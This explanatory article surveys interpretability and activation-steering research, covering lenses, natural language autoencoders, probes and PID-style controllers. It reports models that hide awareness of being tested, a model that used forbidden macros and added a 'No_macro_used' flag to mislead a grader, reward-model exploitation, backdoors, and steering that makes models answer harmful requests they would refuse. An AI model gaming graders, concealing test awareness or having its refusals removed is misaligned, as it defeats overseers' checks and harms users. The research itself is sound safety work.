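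In Anthropic's tests on Claude models, the lens detected a bug in code the model was reading and a prompt injection (text planted to hijack the model) in its search results. The lens's output included the words "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to score well with biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model trained to write malicious code. The lens mostly covers concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is largely unreadable in the first third of the layers.

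Outside checks have had mixed results. Commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues on the paper include an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant, whether or not the comparison with the global workspace theory of human consciousness is correct. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the older logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are tiny by current standards, but the explanation for the logit lens's failures, that layers use different coordinates, should apply to small models too.

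A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a short text instead of a word list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and recovered activations, so the description has to carry information about the original. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance, meaning that their squared error was 20 to 40% of the error from guessing the average activation every time.

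An NLA does use a reward, because its verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning to keep the reconstruction error small (with GRPO, in the versions for open models). This training leaves the model under study unchanged. The method also relies partly on labels, because both copies first learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model might be attending to. Without these summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction kept improving.

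Those starting guesses strongly affect an NLA's descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B that was started from deliberately implausible statements. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible, so good reconstruction does not prove that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make these less common. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. They could check only claims about the text, because there is no known correct answer against which to check claims about what the model is "thinking".

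An advantage of an NLA is that it can reveal something nobody had asked about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

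### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, without mentioning the test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use Python type hints more often in situations that looked like evaluations. They then resampled one model's written reasoning until no detectable mention of an evaluation remained. The gap in type hint use between test-like and ordinary situations was still 7.0%, and in a smaller model it was 65.3%. Searching the reasoning for mentions of a test would not have revealed either gap.

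Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, the model declined to do so and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

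To measure this across many transcripts, they described 50 random tokens from each one and had a grader model look for references to being evaluated. A single reference was enough to flag the transcript. Hand grading of 186 descriptions agreed with the grader 97% of the time. Since nobody can observe directly whether a model takes something for a test, the researchers varied conditions that ought to make it more or less likely:

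| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | More than 5% of transcripts flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness | Flags rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations tested |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Flags fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise |

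On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned being tested. The 4% came from two coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations, which explains the flags.

These results support using NLAs to compare one evaluation with another. The share of transcripts flagged is not the probability that the model believes it is being tested, because checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would flag more transcripts. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than reading the text did, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell on the few sentences where the model expressed that awareness.

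Anthropic found a case closer to reward hacking while testing Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for a training task prohibited macros, but the model used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The model's written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the NLA described the variable as a way to mislead one.

An NLA that writes 500 tokens per description must generate about 500,000 tokens to describe every token of a 1,000-token answer, while a linear probe needs one dot product per token. NLAs are therefore more useful for investigating a few suspicious transcripts than for monitoring a whole training run.

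### Difference-of-means directions

An engineer who already knows what to look for can use a much simpler method, which is to subtract the average activation on one group of examples from the average on another. Du and colleagues got their truthfulness direction this way. Sorting the examples into two groups is a kind of labelling, but the engineer can often do it just by writing prompts. For example, Anthropic's researchers got the steering direction for evaluation awareness by comparing activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested with those on a matched control prompt.

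Take a toy model with two numbers per activation and three examples of each kind:

| | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | (3, 5), (4, 6), (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| Honest answers | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

The difference between the averages is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score is its dot product with that direction. The deceptive average scores 6.4 and the honest average 1.4, so a simple threshold is the midpoint, 3.9. A new activation of (2, 4) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, which is above the threshold, so the detector flags it.

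Difference of means works with few examples, but it ignores how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose the second number also depends on the topic, which gives it four times the variance of the first. If the two numbers vary independently, and each has the same bell-shaped spread in both groups, dividing each part of the difference by its variance gives the best direction. The result is (3, 1) instead of (3, 4), which puts far less weight on the noisy number. A trained probe can learn this correction.

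### Trained probes and how they pool scores

Training a linear probe means adjusting w and b so that its score between 0 and 1, s = σ(w · h + b), minimises

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

where y is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the others. This has the same form as the loss for a reward model, with a label in place of a human comparison.

Labels usually apply to whole texts, while a probe scores every token, so the token scores have to be combined. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, trains the probe by giving each token the label of its text, then scores a new text by its highest token score. If four tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, this maximum is 0.9, while the mean would be 0.325. A probe with attention, like those of Prasad and colleagues, learns how much weight to give each token. If it gives the third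 token a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the text scores 0.67.

The maximum token score catches a brief signal that the mean would dilute, but it raises more false alarms on long texts. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that suits short answers may still be too low for long ones.

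Which signals can be read also depends on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model with a hidden habit of exploiting reward-model errors. NLAs trained just before the middle layer produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, while those trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned only some of its particular biases. A probe at the wrong layer could also miss a signal.

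Probes can detect more than the topics that appear in the text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it.

### How the detectors compare

Wu and colleagues compared detectors on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each detector had 144 training examples per concept. The test included hard cases that used a word related to the concept in a different sense. Methods that learned a direction from labelled examples, such as difference of means, performed best, and SAEs were not competitive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a detector could have improved its score by telling the two models' writing apart. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard cases, so a detector that relied on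 this difference would have done worse on them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons chosen without labelled examples could detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using descriptions of what makes them fire and Jacobian lens readings of what they add. They generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore a reasonable first monitor for a kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of, but a trained classifier is usually better once examples exist.

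Methods can rank differently in investigations than in detection tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why the model that exploited reward-model errors behaved as it did. The model put chocolate in recipes, for example, because its training had included invented documents claiming that reward models prefer this. Agents with an NLA could trace the behaviour to a known reward-model bias even without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected this habit to the model's other habits.

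### Correlation and cause

These tests all show that a signal accompanies some property, but they don't show that the signal helps produce the behaviour. The usual way to test that is to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful experiments also try changes of the same size in random directions.

In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether steering could switch off backdoors in 16 models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Anthropic had earlier published a method for detecting models with backdoors, using a probe direction built from six questions. Steering along a direction built from the same questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone worried about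 a hidden backdoor would not know the trigger.

A signal can also appear too late to have caused the behavior. Anthropic's testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. A separate analysis of which features influenced the output suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and that this outweighed the calculator's result. A monitor for deception might well have flagged the answer, even though the analysis gave no evidence of a plan to deceive.

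Other signals do affect behaviour. In one toy experiment, the system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector of the same kind. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

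The Jacobian lens has passed similar tests. When Anthropic's researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that had been hidden before. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. *J-Space* describes an intervention that disrupted a model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish or reason about that fact, while the model continued to process the language automatically. The same information can apparently take more than one route through a model, so blocking one route may not change the behaviour.

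If a monitor only raises flags, its signal only has to correlate with the behaviour, including on new inputs. Whether the signal causes the behaviour matters more once training penalises the signal. If the behaviour does not depend on the signal, training can remove the signal and keep the behaviour.

### Do directions correspond to concepts?

Difference-of-means directions and linear probes fit well with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Two further claims often accompany it, that adding the directions for two concepts represents both together and that a longer vector represents a concept more strongly. Hewitt's note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a counterexample to each claim.

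To test the claim about length, Hewitt trained a single vector to work at four strengths. At each strength, adding it made a language model perform a different one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. If length only meant intensity, a longer vector would have produced more of the same behavior. To test the claim about addition, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

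Such results are possible because the later layers are nonlinear. A neuron may do nothing until its input passes a threshold, so a longer vector can activate neurons that a shorter one doesn't, and two vectors together can have effects that neither has alone.

Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so they may not resemble anything the model uses by itself. Hewitt, however, sees no reason to call difference-of-means or SAE vectors more natural, points out that optimised vectors steer better, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. That is a fair challenge, but the experiments show only that such vectors exist, not how often a direction taken from ordinary text behaves like this.

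Hewitt accepts that simple steering and linear probes often work, that many concepts are easy to read out, and that some directions may be truly linear. Results from other work support this. Du and colleagues' truthfulness probes also worked on new topics, and difference of means was among the best detectors in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. On the three evaluations where Opus 4.6 showed clear awareness of being tested, lengthening the steering vector against that awareness, over a modest range, steadily reduced both the NLA's flags and the model's own mentions of a test.

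The experiments are stronger evidence against steering than against monitoring, because a probe can score ordinary text accurately even if the model reacts unpredictably to artificial changes. Hewitt advises evaluating every intervention thoroughly rather than inferring its effects from the name of a direction. Monitoring becomes more vulnerable if the monitor's score affects training, because reinforcement learning, like Hewitt's search for vectors, is a form of optimisation.

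## How do steering vectors and feedback controllers change what a model does?

The simplest steering methods make the same change to every token's activation. Others measure how far the activation already points in the chosen direction and use that measurement to set how much to change it, if at all.

For a direction v of length 1, that measurement is the projection v · h, which a difference-of-means detector also uses as its score. For example, if the direction v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation h is (1, 0), the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

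### Adding and removing a direction

Activation addition, h′ = h + αv, adds a steering vector v to the activation h with a constant strength α. If v is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1, the activation (1, 0) becomes (1.6, 0.8), and its projection onto v rises from 0.6 to 1.6. The projection rises by α whatever its starting value.

Directional ablation subtracts whatever the activation already has along the direction:

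h′ = h − (v · h)v

Here ablation subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has a projection of zero. Ablation reduces every activation's projection to zero, so it has no strength to tune. A later layer can still write the concept back into the residual stream, which is a reason to repeat the ablation at each layer.

### Steering to a target

Suppose an engineer wants a projection of 1.0. The activation (1, 0) is 0.4 short, so the right change is 0.4 times the direction, which gives (1.24, 0.32). A fixed addition with α = 1 would overshoot by 0.6. Lowering α to 0.4 would suit this token but not others. A token that starts at −0.2 would only reach 0.2, and one that starts at 1.3 would go up to 1.7 although it needed no change. The rule that works for every token uses the measured projection, with s as the target:

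h′ = h + (s − v · h)v

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) prove in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that this is the smallest change that reaches the target. Any movement at right angles to v makes the change longer without raising the projection. In the example, an engineer would have to add 0.67 if they changed only the first number, or 0.5 if they changed only the second, compared with a change of length 0.4 along v.

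A larger change to the activation can do less harm than the smallest one that reaches the target. Suppose that the first number also represents an unrelated concept. Moving 0.4 along v raises that number by 0.24, while adding 0.5 to the second number reaches the same target without affecting the unrelated concept. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses optimisation to find, among all activations with the required alignment to v, the one that changes least, on average, along the directions of other concepts. The method therefore depends on a good estimate of those directions.

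### Steering only when a condition holds

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, add a threshold to target steering. They train a linear classifier on a model's honest and dishonest answers, which supplies both the direction and the threshold m where the classifier switches from one label to the other. Tokens at or above the threshold stay as they are. Tokens below it get one of two corrections:

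target projection: h′ = h + (s − v · h)v

mirror projection: h′ = h + 2α(m − v · h)v

They set the target s from the average projection of the honest answers. With α = 1, the mirror rule moves a token as far above the threshold as it was below. The table shows what happens to four tokens if the threshold is 0.8 and the target 1.0:

| Projection before steering | Fixed addition, α = 1 | Target projection | Mirror projection |
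|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.78 | 1.78 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The target rule creates a jump, moving a token at 0.79 to 1.0 but leaving one at 0.81 unchanged. The mirror rule avoids this jump but pushes the lowest tokens furthest past the threshold.

All three rules can restore honesty in a model with a malicious system prompt, but their side effects differ. On Llama-3.3-70B, fixed addition lowered scores on three general benchmarks even at its best setting, and it caused the most repetition in conversations of five to ten turns. The mirror rule preserved general ability best. The target rule did nearly as well except when steering Llama towards honesty. Ordinary benchmark prompts produced activations near or below the honesty threshold, so the target rule kept correcting text unrelated to honesty. The mirror rule hardly moves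 tokens just below the threshold, which may be why it preserved general ability better.

An older form of mirror steering uses a classifier with no constant term, so its threshold is zero. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) gives the formula as h′ = h − 2(v · h)v, which subtracts twice as much as ablation does. With v = (0.6, 0.8), it turns (1, 0) into (0.28, −0.96), changing the projection from 0.6 to −0.6 while keeping the activation's length at 1. With a nonzero threshold, the length usually changes.

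The condition can also be part of the steering vector. *PatchBench* (2026) describes AlphaSteer, a method for making models refuse harmful requests. AlphaSteer multiplies the prompt's activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + λΔh

Engineers choose the matrix Δ so that Δh, the vector added to the activation h, is zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is zero for every harmless prompt. If Δh is the refusal direction multiplied by that second number, it adds nothing to a harmless (2, 0) and the whole direction to a harmful (2, 1). Real activations don't separate the two kinds of prompt this cleanly. A harmless prompt unlike those in the training set could have a nonzero second number, and steering would then push it towards refusal.

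### Changing an activation's angle or its length

A projection is the activation's length times the cosine of its angle to v, so activations with different lengths and angles can have the same projection. Adding 0.4v to (1, 0) raises the cosine from 0.6 to 0.78 and the length from 1 to 1.28. Adding it to (10, 0) raises the cosine only to 0.62 and the length by about 2%. The same coefficient therefore changes both angle and length by amounts that vary from token to token.

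Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of an activation's angle and its norm, or length, in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only the angle did almost as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. This fits the way transformers work, since layers normalise an activation's length before processing it.

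They then steered by rotation. With r as the original length, c as the target cosine and w as a direction of length 1 at right angles to v, pointing along the rest of the activation, the steered activation is

h′ = βr(cv + √(1 − c²) w)

Setting β to 1 keeps the length unchanged, as earlier rotation methods did. At the highest target, c = 0.7, raising β to 1.2 cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered concepts varied by at most about 2.5 percentage points across the values of β. The experiment tested no value above 1.2, so the best one may be higher.

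Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strongly steering an activation while keeping its length fixed leaves too little room for the other information the model needs. By the formula, if an activation starts at right angles to v, rotating it to c = 0.7 shrinks the rest of its content to 71% of its former length. With β at 1.2, that content shrinks to 86%. Plain addition leaves it at full length. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose α separately for each token to reach the same cosine, addition also did much less damage than rotation at fixed length. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, because normalisation in the next layer should remove much of the difference.

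Keeping the activations' length constant didn't reliably help in other comparisons either. Rescaling them to their original length after a fixed addition changed the results very little. All these experiments steered at a single layer, three-quarters of the way through the model, and involved fairly simple concepts.

### Layers as steps in time

In engineering, a controller measures the error, the gap between a system's actual state and its target, and uses it to decide how large a correction to make. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to steering by treating a model's layers as successive moments in time. The error at each layer is the difference between the mean activations for prompts with the desired property and for prompts without it, which is also the usual steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector at each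 layer is therefore proportional control, in which the correction is a constant K times the error.

Proportional control has a well-known weakness. A cruise control that pushed only in proportion to the missing speed would settle below the set speed on a steady hill, because it would stop pushing if the gap ever closed. In a simplified model with one number per layer and a constant disturbance d, the error follows

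error(k+1) = (1 − K) × error(k) + d

The error stops changing when K × error = d, so it settles at d/K. With K = 0.5 and d = 0.1, an initial error of 1 shrinks to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on toward 0.2. Raising K to 1.5 lowers the final error to 0.067, but the error swings from 1 to −0.4 to 0.3 on the way. If K is above 2, the swings grow without limit.

In a real model, the disturbance arises partly because the same layer scales the error by different factors for different prompts. Suppose two prompts have errors of 1 and 3, and the layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 2. Multiplying the average error of 2 by the average factor of 1.5 gives a predicted average error of 3 after the layer, but the true average is (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5. The extra 0.5 is a disturbance, and each further layer can add another. Nonlinear effects within a layer also contribute.

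Nguyen and colleagues add two more terms to get a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard design in industry:

push(k) = K × error(k) + K_i × (sum of earlier errors) + K_d × (error(k) − error(k−1))

The integral term, with strength K_i, keeps growing as long as the error stays positive. It can go on pushing when the current error is zero, which is what a steady hill requires. The next table adds an integral term of K_i = 0.1 to the example:

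| Layer | Proportional only | With the integral term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| 7 | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The remaining error disappears after an overshoot. When the error first reaches zero, the sum of past errors is about 2, twice what is needed to cancel the disturbance, and it shrinks only while the error is negative.

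The derivative term should reduce this overshoot by weakening the correction while the error is falling fast, but whether it does depends on the settings. In this example, with K_i = 0.3, a derivative term of K_d = 0.2 reduces the overshoot from 0.60 to 0.55. With K_i = 0.1, the same term increases it slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17, because the error takes longer to reach zero and the sum grows in the meantime. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the derivative term reduces the first overshoot, but their proof assumes that the controllers with and without it have the same error and the same sum just before the peak, which two complete runs would not normally have.

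As expected, measurements in an untrained 150-layer network and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed that proportional steering left a lasting error, the integral term removed it but caused a large overshoot, and the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller. Some error may remain because the integral term can cancel only the kinds of disturbance that steering can produce. Many models have only 26 to 40 layers, which may be too few for the error to settle.

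### How well PID steering works

In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tried to make two models less toxic. They started from Mean-AcT, a proportional method that calculates one layer's steering vector and applies it before calculating the next. They had each model continue 1,000 prompts and counted toxic continuations with a classifier. In Gemma-2-2B, the toxic share fell from 4.17% without steering to 0.68% with Mean-AcT and 0.51% with PID. In Llama-3-8B, it fell from 5.80% to 1.21% and 0.72%, respectively. Mean-AcT alone produced most of the reduction, and the gap between it and PID was about as large as the variation between runs. General knowledge scores dropped by one or two percentage points with either method.

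In a second experiment, they steered seven models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. PID succeeded more often than the plain difference of means in every model. The gain was between 0.3 and 2.3 percentage points in six of them, and in the seventh, Gemma-2-27B, the success rate was 80% rather than 74%. They tested on 104 requests, so two points correspond to about two requests. On a version of Gemma-2-9B with extra training to keep refusing after the first few words, PID succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 23% for the next-best method and 12% for the difference of means.

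They also steered an image generator towards cyberpunk and steampunk styles. At medium steering strengths, PID produced a stronger style than Mean-AcT, but its images matched the original prompt slightly less closely.

Each term had roughly the effect that control theory predicts. Toxicity in Gemma-2-2B fell sharply as the integral gain K_i rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. In Gemma-2-9B, with K_i close to the value that should give the fastest convergence, adding a derivative term of 0.01 raised the success rate on harmful requests from 76.6% to 78.5%.

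### Does the feedback act while the model runs?

PID steering uses feedback only to compute the steering vectors. The errors in its formula are averages over training prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues describe their method as a replacement for the step that computes the vectors. Activation addition then applies the same vectors to every new prompt, however far that prompt's activations are from the target. Skifstad and colleagues call the result effectively "open-loop", the engineering term for control without live measurement.

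Target-projection steering measures each token's projection as the model runs. It is a proportional controller with K = 1, so it removes the whole error at the layer where it acts, though later layers can reintroduce it.

Skifstad and colleagues go a step further with Activation-LQR, named after the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control theory. At each layer, it measures the shortfall from a target projection s and adds

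u = (s − v · h)Gv

The matrix G accounts for how later layers will change the push. If the next layer doubles any change along v, for example, a smaller push now is enough. The engineer calculates G in advance for each layer, minimising a weighted sum of squared errors and squared pushes over the whole model. This assumes that a layer transforms small changes in much the same way whatever the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity of these transformations across prompts reached about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 in early and late layers, but was around 0.5 in middle layers, even for prompts about the same subject.

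They compared the method with PID steering and with Setpoint-PID, a PID controller of their own that measures errors at run time:

| Share of toxic continuations | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16% | 5.14% | 3.26% |
| Mean-AcT, vectors fixed in advance | 0.50% | 0.72% | 3.64% |
| PID, vectors fixed in advance | 0.86% | 0.70% | 3.52% |
| Setpoint-PID, errors measured at run time | 0.80% | 0.66% | 0.60% |
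| Activation-LQR, errors measured at run time | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Skifstad and colleagues found that PID with fixed vectors did no better than Mean-AcT on Gemma, where Nguyen and colleagues had found an advantage for PID. Neither method helped on Qwen. Run-time measurement made a clear difference to PID only on Qwen. Activation-LQR was the most effective method on all three models, although the perplexity of Gemma's output, as measured by another model, rose from 9.0 to 12.3. When they steered Qwen towards truthful answers, a combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 53 to 76, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 79% to 72%. They tuned the rival methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

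A controller can also adjust its steering strength from one generated token to the next. In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that writes music. They steered through a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the 128 strongest of its 4,096 features, so a weak push is lost. Their controller measured whether the steered features had survived this cutoff and adjusted the strength at every step. With the proportional term alone, the strength averaged 0.66, too little to get past the cutoff. Adding the integral term raised the average to 1.14. The full controller averaged 1.15 and raised the pitch about as much as a fixed strength of 3.0 did. When they steered towards longer notes, however, fewer notes stayed in key with feedback (84.7%) than at a fixed strength of 1.0 (91.3%).

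The error can also come from outside the model. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. To make a robot move higher, for instance, the controller sets a target of twice the starting height and updates the strength of individual neurons as the measured height changes. Constant strengths often stopped the robot from completing its task because they were not adjusted for what had happened since the start.

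The hard part of controlling a chatbot is finding a measurable quantity that matches the behavior we want. A run-time controller can ensure that an activation's projection onto a chosen direction reaches a target value, but that projection is only a proxy for honesty or harmlessness. If the direction is wrong, a better controller applies the wrong change more accurately.

### Six tests of control

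A steering method can do well on one measure and still be hard to control. Zhang therefore proposes six separate tests in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*:

| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Reachability | Does the output get close to a specified target at the normal strength? |
| Signed reversal | Does subtracting the same change from an example that is already at the target undo the behaviour? |
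| Dose response | Does more steering steadily produce more of the effect? |
| Feedback controllability | Can a controller hit several different targets by adjusting only the strength? |
| Off-target preservation | Do outputs on unrelated prompts stay the same? |
| Held-out reuse | Does the steering work on prompts that played no part in choosing it? |

Zhang steered small models at a few internal sites, usually no more than eight. One algorithm, Driver-OMP, picks sites whose combined effects best reproduce the desired change. Another, Coverage-Driver, favours sites that together help on as many prompts as possible. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on Qwen3-4B, refusal on Qwen3-1.7B, and the sentiment of short texts on GPT-2 small.

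On the multiple-choice questions, the result depended mainly on where the directions came from. In one condition, Zhang computed a new direction for every test question by comparing the model's activations on it with those on a version in which the right answer and a wrong one had swapped places. The target was the model's preference for the right answer in the swapped version. In the second condition, Zhang averaged such differences over training questions and used the same directions for every test question. Coverage-Driver reached the target in all eight repetitions of the experiment with question-specific directions and in none with fixed ones. On humanities questions, its feedback controller hit 46 of 48 targets with question-specific directions and 8 with fixed ones. Six of the 48 targets would have been met without steering.

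On science and mathematics questions, stronger steering along a fixed direction moved the output steadily towards the target in four repetitions and steadily away from it in the other four. One possible reason is that moving the right answer from A to C changes the activations differently from moving it from D to B, so their average has no consistent meaning. Question-specific directions avoid this problem, but they require the experimenter to know the right answer already. The feedback controller also requires the right answer, because its error depends on how strongly the model prefers that answer.

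Refusal failed in a different way. All 48 curves rose steadily as steering strength increased, yet no repetition reached the target at normal strength or passed the reversal test. A smooth response to steering strength is common evidence for a steering vector, but it does not guarantee that an engineer can reach a chosen result or undo it.

Steering had large side effects. Zhang measured the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions on 32 unrelated prompts and set a limit of 0.001, about as much as a shift from 50/50 to 52/48 between two possible tokens. The average for multiple-choice steering ranged from 0.11 to 0.58, and even 0.11 corresponds to a shift from 50/50 to about 72/28. Sentiment steering always exceeded the limit, by a factor of roughly 5 to 12, and only Driver-OMP's refusal steering sometimes met it. Zhang's general method allows a penalty for side effects, but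 the multiple-choice and refusal experiments didn't include one, so smaller side effects may be possible.

The choice of sites carried over to new questions much better than the directions and strengths did. When Zhang kept the sites that Driver-OMP had chosen but recalculated the directions and strengths for new questions, steering achieved about 99% of the desired change, compared with about 2% when all three stayed fixed. Fixed sentiment steering averaged 94%, but it varied widely between repetitions and never passed the reversal test. A fixed steering vector seems more likely to work for a general quality such as sentiment than for something whose right direction changes with every prompt.

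## Does steering make an RLHF-trained model more robust?

Steering a finished model comes too late to correct flawed human labels or reduce the pressure to maximise an imperfect reward. At most, it can counteract the resulting behaviour, such as agreeing with false claims. Steering can still act on unusual inputs, because they arrive while the model is running, and most tests of steering as a safeguard involve them. These tests use finished chat models, so they measure what steering adds to post-training.

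Steering also has an easier alternative, which is prompting. If telling a model to be honest works as well as pushing its activations towards honesty, engineers have little reason to steer, especially since prompts also work on models whose activations they can't access.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and steering on AxBench

AxBench, the benchmark on which difference of means did well as a detector, also tests steering. Wu and colleagues used the same concepts and the same two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Many of the concepts were narrow, such as terms related to apple trees. The model had to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A judge model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

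score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, as it is for a model that just repeats "apple tree".

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five others. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and Gemma read it before the instruction. The table averages the two layers tested in each model:

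| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small adjustment to the prompt's activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | Adds a fixed vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds a feature's vector | 0.16 | 0.17 |
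| Linear probe | Adds the probe's direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting tied for first place on the smaller model and was easily the best method on the larger one, which follows instructions better. The linear probe was among the best detectors, with an AUROC of 0.94, but was nearly the worst at steering. A direction that separates two kinds of text evidently doesn't always make a model write either kind. With every method, stronger steering also made the models follow the instruction less well.

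*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a prompting score of 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, almost the same as the original score. Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because their features were poorly labelled. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and label the features and came close to the LoRA score, though this would still be lower than the prompting score.

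AxBench measures how well a method controls a model on ordinary requests, which isn't one of the three kinds of robustness. A method that is poor at making a model mention apple trees could still be useful against someone trying to make the model misbehave.

### When a user tries to override the prompt

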